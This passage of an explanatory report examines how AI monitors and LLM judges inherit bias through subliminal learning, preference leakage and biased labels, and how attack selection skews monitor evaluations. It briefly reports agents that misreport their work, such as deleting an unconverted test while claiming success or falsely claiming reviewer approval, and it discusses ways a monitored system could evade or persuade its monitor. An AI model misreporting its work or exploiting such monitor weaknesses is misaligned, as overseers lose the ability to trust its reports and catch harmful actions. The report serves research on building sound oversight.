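The reproduction confirmed the effect but found that it varied widely. Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals. In the most extreme example, Qwen 2.5 7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% for the control. Qwen students whose teacher favoured elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name that animal. Preferences passed less strongly through chess moves than through numbers, and one of the three models, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

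Inspecting the data would not have revealed the preference. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell numbers generated by the teacher that favored pandas from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is random guessing.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, which they calculate as an average over many prompts:

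v = average of (activity with the owl instruction − activity with a neutral instruction)

This shift makes the model talk about owls, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. A student that starts from the same model can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for owls. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed over half of the preference. In a different model, a preference for owls would affect the numbers differently, so training on the same data would not give that model the preference.

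*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied preferences for cities, animals and colours. It found that training also increased preferences for things similar to the teacher's favourite, often by more than it increased the preference for the favourite itself. A developer who tests for one known bias could therefore miss a related one that grew more.

### How far the effect depends on a shared base model

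Early work suggested that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that this is not strictly necessary. They used small models whose history they knew exactly, trained students on numbers generated by a teacher, and counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's favorite animal than any control student. The last column shows how much the probability of naming that animal rose in those students.

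| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

When the training data consisted of numbers, using a different base model for the student than for the teacher removed most of the effect but not all of it. The models had between 160 million and about a billion parameters, and many of the strongest transfers between different models came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

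A second distillation experiment used richer data than numbers. The student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token. The teacher's preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and identical models had no consistent advantage. Much of the preference passed through the probabilities of the animals' names, which the teacher had raised slightly even where the text didn't mention animals. When Tang and colleagues excluded those names, almost none of the effect remained between two models of different sizes.

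Other researchers have transferred preferences between model families using ordinary sentences, after filtering out every mention of the subject. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes a method that transfers a bias by selecting pairs from an existing preference dataset, so the teacher doesn't have to write anything.

The effect can also disappear when the training method or the instructions change. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues found it with full training in one very small model. Instructions mattered too. One student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but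 in only 0.9% under another. A monitor might therefore show a hidden preference in use but not in a test with differently worded instructions, or the other way round.

### Judges that favour their own students

Preference leakage affects a judge's verdicts on a student model even when the two have entirely different base models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the resulting students in pairwise comparisons.

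Suppose student A wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when student B's teacher does. A's average win rate is 50%, and its win rate with its own teacher is 20% above that. The same is true of B. The preference leakage score is the average of these two excesses, so it is 20%. Because both judges compare the same two students, a real difference in quality cannot produce a high score by itself.

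The scores were 24% to 28% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16% to 22% for Llama and Gemini. They were close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. That doesn't prove these two judges were neutral, since two judges with the same bias towards one student would also score zero.

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

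| Model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model that had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from an older or newer series in the judge's family | 2.8% |

The second row shows that the bias can pass through an intermediate model almost undiminished. Mixing in other training data reduced the score in proportion, but there was no threshold below which the judge's data was safe to include. The score fell to 5.2% when the teacher only chose between pairs of answers and the student learned from those choices.

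The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, so their bias did not depend on recognising them. Yet a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students had evidently copied their teachers' style and format. In one test, having another model rewrite the answers in a different style cut the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was also smaller on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, than on writing or programming.

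All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, but newer work has similar results. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), the image-reading model LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour later models that inherited parts of its training process. Awuni and colleagues report that judges favour their own families even without such a link, and that the choice of judges changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

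### A monitor built on the same base model as the agent

If the monitor and the agent start from the same base model, they initially assign the same probability to every answer, so the implicit reward, log p_A − log p_B, is always zero. The monitor therefore starts out favouring the same answers as the agent, to the same degree, and any objection it raises has to come from its instructions, its later training or the evidence in the case.

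A model can write bad code and still recognise it as bad, as GPT-5 did almost perfectly in the self-attribution experiments when its code appeared in a fresh context. A bias shared by the monitor and the agent is more likely to matter when a case has no clear answer, such as when an agent helps a colleague by going slightly beyond what its user allowed. A monitor with the same values may consider that reasonable for the same reason the agent did. This would add to the correlated mistakes that already limit the value of a second monitor.

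Subliminal learning adds a danger only if the developer trains the monitor on material from the agent or a closely related model, not if the monitor only reads that material. A developer might train a monitor on thousands of an agent's transcripts, filtered to remove anything harmful, to teach it what normal work looks like. If the agent had a hidden harmful tendency and shared the monitor's base model, the monitor might pick up some of that tendency from the harmless transcripts. This is an inference from experiments that mostly tested whether a preference for an animal passed from one model to another, and the limits that Nief and colleagues found would apply here too.

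Bias can also pass from the monitor to the agent if the developer uses the monitor's verdicts as training rewards. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a judge with a favourite animal chose between number sequences that a neutral copy of the same model had written. Training the copy on those choices usually moved it towards the judge's favourite when the researchers calculated the choices from the judge's internal probabilities. The effect disappeared when the judge stated its choices in words, as judges normally do.

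In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a judge's probabilities as scores to train a student model with a standard form of reinforcement learning. They found transfer in 17 of 46 combinations of model, animal and type of text, but the typical effect changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by only about 7%. They detected no transfer with judges from a different model family or with larger judges from the student's own family. When they gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, it affected the student's answers in four of twelve combinations.

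These results give a developer some reason to build the monitor on a different base model. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so the closest relationships in these experiments may be common in practice. But the experiments measured favourite animals, scores for single words and choices between chatbot answers, not how many harmful actions a monitor missed because of bias inherited from its base or teacher model. A slant in any of these measures could raise a monitor's miss rate or its false alarm rate, or affect neither.

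Giving the monitor and agent different base models is not enough to prevent favouritism if the agent learned from the monitor's outputs. Li's judges favoured their student models even though the base models differed. A company recreates that arrangement if it distils a small agent from its largest model and then uses the largest model as the monitor. An outside buyer may be unable to check for this because most developers do not disclose their training data. The agent's outputs might offer some evidence, since *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites work in which student models kept detectable traces of their teachers.

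If a monitor has to be related to the model it oversees, the developer can measure the bias and correct for it. Li and colleagues used answers that people had already compared to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred models trained on its outputs than wrongly preferred their rivals. The difference was 17.8 percentage points. A remedy based on prompting did not reduce it (18.3 points), but adjusting the scores with a separate set of cases cut it to 7.3. The correction relies on people's judgements to identify mistaken preferences, so the corrected monitor would inherit any bias in those judgements.

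## How human labels and uneven data make monitors unfair to some people

Developers usually treat people's judgements as the correct answers when they train or test a monitor, so the monitor can learn prejudices from its labellers as well as from its base model or teacher model. Most of the evidence comes from content moderators, which are monitors that flag text that looks hateful or unsafe, whether people wrote it or AI systems wrote it for them.

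### From a labeller's prejudice to a false alarm

Developers often pay crowd workers to label posts as harmful or harmless. Speakers of African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans, are under-represented among these workers, according to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021). *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts in African American English as racist. The raters' race made no difference to these ratings, so hiring a more diverse group may not be enough to remove this bias.

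A classifier then learns which words predict the label. Suppose a harmless expression appears in 100 training posts and labellers call 60 of them offensive. The classifier learns that:

P("offensive" label | expression) = 0.6

A monitor trained on human labels cannot distinguish an expression that signals abuse from one that the labellers just disliked. It gives high scores to new harmless posts that contain the disliked expression, and the people who use that expression most get the most false alarms.

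Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, traced bias from human labels to classifiers in two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They used a program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely labellers were to have called it offensive or abusive, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.35. The team then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly classified as offensive 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second classifier's rates of wrongly labelling tweets "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%.

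The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. It made errors on only 5.7% of those tweets, so with a false alarm rate of 46.3%, at most about 12% of them had any label other than "offensive". The classifier could therefore score well by calling nearly everything offensive. The true false alarm rate may also be higher, because flagging a harmless tweet counts as correct if labellers had wrongly called it offensive.

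Other researchers soon found the same pattern. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets, and the classifiers trained on each collection flagged African American English more often. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that a widely used open classifier still scored text in African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average.

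Biased classifiers can also affect later models, because developers use them to remove harmful text from training data. These classifiers disproportionately remove text by or about minorities. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that this can make later models worse at understanding minority dialects.

### Detectors that mistake simple English for AI writing

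A monitor can be unfair even without biased labels if it relies on a feature that is more common in some people's writing. Many detectors of AI-written text rely on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words in a text. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity, but so does the writing of people with a limited English vocabulary.

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers and 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the non-native speakers' essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.2% of the American essays. When ChatGPT made the non-native speakers' word choices sound more native, their rate fell to 11.8%. When it simplified the vocabulary in the American essays, their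 rate rose to 56.7%.

The samples were small, and the two groups of essays differed in more than the writers' first language. The detection company Turnitin replied that it had found a significant gap only in texts shorter than 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Similar worries exist about autistic writers, but the evidence so far is anecdotal.

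A much larger study, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), suggests that the choice of detector matters most. It tested 13 detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company, and on the edited versions. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT's release, false alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector. Editing by native speakers lowered one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 19.9% to 27.3%, which suggests that unpolished English isn't the whole problem. The editors hardly changed how varied the vocabulary was, which may explain why their work had a different effect from ChatGPT's. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it cannot show how large the gap between the two groups is now.

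### Dialects and languages

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested safety filters for image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 image requests, about half of them harmful, in five English dialects. The table shows the results for one open filter, with d′ calculated from its error rates.

| Variety of English | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 28.4% | 15.6% | 1.6 |
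| African American | 11.9% | 32.4% | 1.6 |
| Chicano | 23.9% | 43.8% | 0.9 |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 25.9% | 21.3% | 1.4 |
| Indian | 30.6% | 15.7% | 1.5 |
| Jamaican | 26.8% | 8.0% | 2.0 |

The filter told harmful requests from harmless ones equally well in African American English and standard English, but it flagged requests in African American English on weaker evidence of harm. A separate threshold for each dialect would remove that gap, but it could not make up for the filter's much poorer ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Chicano English (a variety common among Mexican Americans).

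Other filters made different mistakes. OpenAI's moderation service almost never flagged harmless requests in any dialect, but it missed 73.1% of harmful ones in African American English and 74.6% in Jamaican English, compared with 70.0% in standard English. Misspellings that changed the requests about as much mostly had much smaller effects, so the filters were apparently reacting to the dialects and not just to unfamiliar text. However, no native speakers checked the dialect versions of the requests, which may exaggerate or misrepresent how people write.

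Differences between languages can be larger. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open moderators in eleven languages. The harmful cases expressed hatred without slurs or insults. The harmless cases resembled hate speech, such as posts quoting it to condemn it, so the false alarm rates are far higher than they would be on ordinary messages. The table shows results for the two strongest moderators in four of the languages.

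| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B, false alarms | Qwen3Guard 8B, misses | PolyGuard, false alarms | PolyGuard, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 63.0% | 5.0% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both moderators missed far more hate in Hindi than in any other language, but they also had their lowest false alarm rates there, so a developer who counted only false alarms would conclude that they treated Hindi speakers best. PolyGuard had its highest false alarm rate in Arabic and also missed more hate there than in any language except Hindi. Its AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.87 in English, 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi. Native speakers, by contrast, averaged 86% accuracy on the same Arabic cases and 92% on the Hindi ones.

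Larger models did not close the gap. The large version of Qwen3Guard had a substantially higher AUROC than the small version in nine languages, but barely improved in Arabic and Hindi. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on another moderator, attributes such failures to too little training in making safety decisions in those languages. That cannot be the full explanation, because PolyGuard's training included both Arabic and Hindi. But much of that kind of training data is machine-translated from English and may not resemble what people write. Sabadin and colleagues work for or advise a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in finding fault with existing moderators. However, they used public test cases and released their results.

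None of these experiments tested monitors of AI agents. Such a monitor could make similar mistakes when checking whether a user gave permission, if the user wrote in a dialect or language it processes poorly.

### Religion, identity and politics

A moderator can also treat people unfairly because of what others write about them. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 that were harmless. On the same partly AI-written dataset, its AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.49 for statements about Jewish people and 0.50 for those about Muslims, compared with 0.76 for those about women. OpenAI's service scored between 0.82 and 0.93 for all eight groups, so such large gaps are avoidable.

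A word's meaning can depend on who says it. Some communities have reclaimed slurs that others used against them, and now use them with pride or affection. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight models on 300 posts labelled by members of the affected communities. One purpose-built moderator, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The models did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities, where nearly all of them agreed with the labellers less often than expected by chance. Most of the models date from 2024, and stronger ones might do better.

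Evidence about political bias is mixed. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models left-wing or right-wing characters to play, and two of the larger models became more sensitive to hate speech against their own side. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) found no correlation between a character's politics and its verdicts on hateful memes. Both studies tested assigned characters, so they reveal little about the political bias of a monitor that hasn't been assigned one.

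### What a gap of one percentage point means

Suppose a monitor flags 1% of harmless messages from group A and 2% of those from group B. If each group sends a million harmless messages, the monitor wrongly flags 10,000 from A and 20,000 from B.

This gap has little effect on overall accuracy. If 900,000 of a million harmless messages come from A and 100,000 from B, error rates of 1% and 2% produce 9,000 + 2,000 = 11,000 wrong flags, and the monitor classifies 98.9% of the messages correctly. Lowering B's rate to 1% would close the gap but raise accuracy only to 99.0%. Lowering A's rate from 1% to 0.8% would prevent 1,800 errors instead of 1,000, so a developer who only wanted higher accuracy would do that first, and the gap would grow.

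The gap also widens if penalties depend on repeated flags. Suppose a platform suspends anyone with three flags in 100 messages, and false alarms are independent. About 8% of people in group A who send 100 harmless messages would be suspended, compared with 32% in group B, where the false alarm rate is twice as high.

Accuracy can also hide which kind of mistake a moderator makes. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested models on seven sets of cases, about half of them harmless. Llama 3.1 8B, with 54% accuracy, flagged 85% of the harmless content and missed 8% of the harmful content. OLMo 2 7B, with 68% accuracy, flagged 10% and missed 54%. Accuracy alone doesn't show that Llama's errors mostly silence people while OLMo's mostly leave them unprotected.

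### Why a monitor cannot be fair by every measure

Equal false alarm rates are one standard of fairness. Another is equal precision, the share of a monitor's flags that are correct, so that a flag means the same thing whichever group it concerns. The two standards usually conflict when harmful messages are more common in one group than in the other. If p is the share of a group's messages that are harmful (its base rate), then:

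false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × hit rate

Suppose 2% of group A's messages are harmful and 1% of group B's are. The ratio of harmful to harmless messages is then about twice as large for A. If the monitor has the same hit rate and precision for both groups, its false alarm rate has to be about twice as high for A.

If the monitor instead has a 1% false alarm rate and a 90% hit rate for both groups, its precision is 65% for A and 48% for B. More than half of the flags against B's members are then mistakes, compared with about a third of those against A's. The groups can have equal false alarm rates and equal precision only if their hit rates differ. If the monitor catches 90% of the harmful messages from B, it would have to catch only 45% of those from A. All three measures can be equal across the groups if the base rates are the same or if the monitor never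 raises a false alarm.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a larger example, in which two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. At a shared threshold, precision is similar for both (73.1% and 68.5%), but the first group has a higher false alarm rate (26.7% versus 9.3%) and the second has a higher miss rate (52.6% versus 28.2%). Lowering the second group's threshold brings both of its error rates to about 27%, close to the first group's, but reduces its precision to about 54%.

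Which measure should come first depends on what happens after a flag. Equal miss rates may matter most if a flag only leads to a second look, but there is a stronger case for equal false alarm rates if it leads directly to a punishment.

Developers also have to check where the base rates come from. If they estimate them from biased labels, one group may appear to write more harmful messages only because labellers disliked its dialect. A monitor could then have equal precision across groups when measured against the same labels, and still reproduce the labellers' prejudice.

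### Remedies and what they cost

Sap and colleagues tried to improve the labels. They asked crowd workers to rate whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, with 0 for no, 0.5 for maybe and 1 for yes. They told some workers each tweet's likely dialect and asked others to consider the author's likely race. Either prompt lowered the average rating for tweets in African American English from 0.55 to 0.44. Relabelling a large dataset this way would be expensive, and the experiment did not show whether the workers also became more forgiving of real abuse.

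Developers can also change the training without changing the labels. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training to penalise a classifier for relying on signs of dialect. This substantially reduced false alarms for African American English, with little loss of detection elsewhere.

Making the training data more balanced may help, even with only a few added examples. When Kim and colleagues trained a filter only on standard English, its false alarm rates for the dialects differed from its standard English rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The difference fell to 5.2 points when 0.5% of the training data was in dialect, and to 0.1 points at 1%, or about 40 examples. At 0.5%, showing the filter the dialect examples more often during training cut the difference further, to 3.0 points. However, results varied widely between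 training runs, and the same model wrote the dialect examples for both training and testing. Real speakers vary more, so a developer would probably need many more examples.

*CREST* (2025) proposes covering 100 languages, including those with little data, by training on 13 well-resourced languages chosen to represent clusters of similar ones. This saves much labelling but relies on machine translation. PolyGuard's results in Arabic also show that even direct training in a language may not be enough.

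A monitor that follows written instructions is easier to change. Chance and Chang added a line to one moderator's policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The moderator's average estimate of the probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for genuine abuse. It made fewer mistakes overall but was more likely to miss real attacks on the same communities. Giving two other models definitions of reclaimed and abusive language made their verdicts worse.

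Setting a separate threshold for each group avoids retraining the monitor, but it requires knowing or estimating which group a person belongs to. Many platforms would not want to collect that information, and software that predicts someone's race from their writing can be wrong.

Whatever the remedy, the developer has to measure both error rates for each group. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a monitor's true error rate is 10% for each of ten groups and the developer tests 100 cases from each, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 9 points by chance. Reliably detecting one group with an error rate 10 points higher takes about 200 cases per group, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. To distinguish the 1% and 2% false alarm rates in the example, the developer would need about 2,300 harmless cases from each group, according to a standard calculation.

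Developers can also change only a person's identity and keep everything else the same. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, includes a test in which a model decides whether to remove, review or keep a post about someone's remark at a public meeting. Only the phrase that identifies the speaker changes, so a consistent difference in verdicts must come from the identity.

### Where automated moderators do better than people

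Sabadin and colleagues found that moderators did clearly worse than individual native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. The main exception was French, where three moderators matched or beat the native speakers. But those speakers had called 55% of the harmless French cases hateful, so the cases were probably ambiguous, and the French result is weak evidence that the moderators understood the language better.

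Automated moderators have clearer advantages in cost and consistency. Hartmann and colleagues cite reports of human moderators who earned as little as $1.80 an hour and suffered severe mental health problems from the material they had to read. In Hu's experiment, models' error rates hardly changed across repeated tests, though the settings left little room for variation. That consistency makes any unfairness easier to measure.

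Hartmann's team sent more than five million queries to the five services, including sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned. Nobody could test a human moderator that thoroughly, and a person who saw the same sentence with different groups would soon guess the purpose of the test. If a developer finds a bias in a model and manages to fix it, they can apply the correction to every copy.

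## What a robust monitor would need, and which tests could show it

A developer can correct every copy of an AI monitor at once, but must first find out what is wrong with it. The failures found so far suggest that a monitor would be hard to sway if it met five conditions. It would judge evidence instead of the monitored system's account, work in a fresh context, come from a different training lineage, have known error rates for each group of people it affects, and have people check a sample of its verdicts. Researchers have tested parts of most of these conditions, largely on LLM judges and content moderators, but none of the experiments combined all five in one monitor.

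### Evidence instead of the system's account

Judging evidence is the requirement with the most direct support. Plausible explanations led Cai's judges to accept more wrong answers, and Arslan's auditor did better without the agents' conclusions whenever those conclusions were wrong. An agent's summary of its own work is an especially poor basis for a verdict. In one real coding session that Zhang studied, an agent reported converting a set of tests, although it had deleted one it failed to convert. Other agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. A monitor can check both kinds of claim if it can see the files and the review log.

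The drawback is that the monitor loses information. Guan and colleagues found that monitors do better with an agent's written reasoning than with its actions alone. That reasoning has been closer to evidence than to an agent's account of itself, because a model writes it to solve the problem and not to convince anyone. But the difference may be shrinking. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported in October 2026 that Google's Gemini 4 Argon sometimes treated its chain of thought as having an audience. Reasoning that an agent writes for its monitor deserves no more trust than any other explanation the agent gives.

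One compromise is to let the agent's reasoning raise the monitor's suspicion but never lower it. An agent that intends harm has a strong motive to justify its actions and no motive to confess, so a confession is much stronger evidence than a justification. This rule would cause extra false alarms when the reasoning contains an honest and correct explanation, and none of the experiments so far measured how many.

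### When a monitor may drop an objection

Excluding the system's account altogether would also exclude corrections. Strange Loop Canon considers a rule for letting some of them through. If a monitor objects that the record doesn't show that a policy requirement was met, it may change its verdict to "compliant" only if the monitored system supplies admissible evidence that satisfies the requirement, or if the monitor openly withdraws the requirement and says why.

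In the case of the model with weak results for small businesses, the system offered to disclose the weakness and leave the rest to later testing. An offer to disclose doesn't meet the policy's requirement, so under this rule the objection would stand until the developer published the disclosure.

The blog's author calls the rule extremely stringent. It requires the policy's writers to foresee everything that might happen, which defeats much of the purpose of using a language model as an auditor. The rule also leaves unclear what counts as new evidence, since a better analysis of the same facts can be a good reason to change one's mind.

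The rule blocks less than this objection suggests. It requires evidence that meets the monitor's requirement, but that evidence need not be new, so the system can point to a document in the record that the monitor overlooked. The system can also argue that the requirement doesn't apply, which can lead the monitor to withdraw it. The rule still blocks the argument that the existing facts meet the requirement, for example because the weak results came from eleven unusual customers and could easily be due to chance. A developer could count such an analysis as evidence if ordinary code can reproduce it.

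Withdrawal is the weaker point, because a monitor that can be pressured into treating an unmet requirement as a caveat might just as easily be pressured into withdrawing it. But each withdrawal is clearly recorded, so a person or a fresh monitor can review it, and the developer can track which requirements monitors withdraw most often.

Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how often the monitor's objections are mistaken. Call that share q, and let a wrong pass cost c times as much as a wrong block. In the blog's experiment, replies without new evidence wrongly overturned an objection in 12% of cases. Suppose that such replies also correct 60% of mistaken objections (an invented figure, because the experiment had no mistaken objections), and that the rule prevents both kinds of change. It then does more good than harm if:

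c × 0.12 × (1 − q) > 0.60 × q

If a wrong pass and a wrong block are equally bad, q has to be below about 17% to justify the rule. But when harm is rare, most objections are mistaken. If 11 of every 12 alarms are false, a wrong pass would have to be 55 times as bad as a wrong block. The rule therefore suits a decision such as whether to release a model, where a wrong approval does serious harm and there is time to collect evidence. It is much less suitable for a monitor that interrupts a programmer's agent, unless evidence is easy to supply. In Claude Code it often is, since the user can give permission in one sentence.

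Strange Loop Canon found that a reminder to stay independent reduced the failures, but it did not test the rule. A proper test would include mistaken objections and count both the errors the rule prevents and the corrections it blocks.

### A fresh context and a different lineage

Khullar's experiments support a fresh context strongly, at least for short tasks.

Using a fresh monitor for each check mostly adds reading. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps that each add 5,000 tokens to the record. A fresh monitor that reads the record once, at the end, processes 500,000 tokens but cannot stop anything. One that starts afresh after every step and reads everything so far processes about 25 million, or 50 times as many. Companies can reduce the computation by reusing some of it when the beginning of a text hasn't changed, but the last few reviews still involve very long records. A fresh context removes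 the monitor's bias toward its own earlier turns and verdicts, but it doesn't prevent the misses caused by length, so long sessions also need a neutral list of facts or reminders within the transcript.

The case for using a monitor from a different lineage is weaker. Judges do favour models that learned from them, but Jha found no measurable gain in detecting sabotaged code from mixing model families. An unrelated monitor also has considerable drawbacks. A developer's own internal models may be the strongest available to it, so it would have to show confidential sessions to a rival's model, settle for a weaker one, or train a second model from scratch.

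A direct test would compare two monitors, one related to the agent under review and one unrelated, that have equal error rates on other companies' agents. If the related monitor missed more of the reviewed agent's harmful actions, lineage would matter. Otherwise, the developer should probably choose whichever monitor makes fewer mistakes.

### Error rates by group and human checks

Researchers have measured content moderators' error rates by dialect, language and religion, but they did not break down results this way in the experiments on monitors of agents. GovAI recommends that companies report four figures about their monitors: the share of model outputs monitored, the share of artificial attacks the monitors send to human reviewers, the share of those the reviewers escalate, and the time detection takes. It also recommends making the artificial attacks resemble real ones, but none of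 its recommendations here concerns differences between groups of people.

To test a monitor for bias, a developer could start with the user's permission, because that is where the monitor depends most on a person's wording. Native speakers would rewrite the same permission in several dialects and languages while the agent's actions stayed identical, so any consistent difference in verdicts would have to come from the wording. The test would need thousands of harmless sessions, which are easy to find but would be expensive to rewrite. Even accurate results wouldn't settle which measure of fairness should take priority.

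Human reviewers who see only what the monitor flags can remove false alarms, but they can't catch attacks the monitor missed. They can also dismiss real attacks that it flagged. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks and reviewers escalate 80% of those, the company acts on only 72% of all attacks.

To find misses, people have to read some of the sessions the monitor passed, and a random sample is a poor way to find rare harm. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions are harmful and the monitor misses one. A team that reads 500 of the passed sessions has about a 5% chance of finding it. If each session runs to 10,000 words, reading them would take about 330 hours. Random samples work better for common problems. If 2% of sessions are harmful and the monitor misses 10% of those, 500 passed sessions would contain one missed case on average.

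A developer can improve the odds of finding harmful cases the monitor missed by drawing more of the sample from cases it rated just below its threshold. Adding harmful cases with known answers would also show how often the reviewers themselves miss something, and would keep them from expecting every case to be harmless. The reviewers should see the original record before the monitor's verdict, because people who check a model's labels tend to start agreeing with them. Random rechecks were part of the reforms that made Gujarat's auditors more honest, but those inspectors repeated a physical measurement, while reviewers of an agent's record have only their own reading of it.

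### Why a low miss rate can mislead

*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) points out that developers could use reliable measurements of a monitor to work out how much monitoring, and what kind, they need to use a powerful agent safely. But real examples of serious harm are scarce, especially before a company releases a model, so developers mostly test monitors on artificial examples.

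*Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how researchers made the test cases.

In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI had used in production. They kept the setting and the tasks fixed and changed only how they produced the harmful behaviour. With a single method, the monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%, depending on how far they had optimised that method. They had optimised only against other monitors, but the attacks still worked on this one.

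A miss rate is an average over kinds of cases, and the mix in the test may differ from the mix in use. Suppose a monitor misses 0.2% of crude attacks and 23% of refined ones. If a tenth of real attacks are refined, it misses 2.5% overall, and if half are, it misses 11.6%. Testing it on 10,000 crude attacks would give a very precise estimate of the miss rate for crude attacks, but not of the overall rate. A monitored system can also evade detection more often by using only refined attacks, in which case the monitor would miss 23% of them.

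Immunity to persuasion is particularly hard to show by testing, because an immune AI monitor would have to resist every message a monitored system might send, and a test covers only the messages its designers thought of. A developer who tried only the cruder cues from the first Wharton study, for example, might have concluded that newer models could not be persuaded.

Artificial cases can also be too easy to spot. Griffin and colleagues found that some contain visible traces of the test, such as an agent reasoning about a "side task" that is not in the instructions the monitor can read. A monitor might flag the odd remark without detecting the harm, and so score better than it would in real use. They therefore say that a developer who cites a miss rate as evidence about real use needs a separate argument that the test cases are informative. How to make that argument convincing is an open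 problem.

OpenAI draws cases from recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and deliberate attempts to defeat its monitors. Each source makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. Recorded incidents are real, but they include only those that somebody noticed, so they probably under-represent the most subtle ones. Separate miss rates for each source would be more useful than one combined figure.

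### Claims for outside evaluators to test

A developer that tests its own monitor also chooses the test cases, much as factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. It warns that this may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

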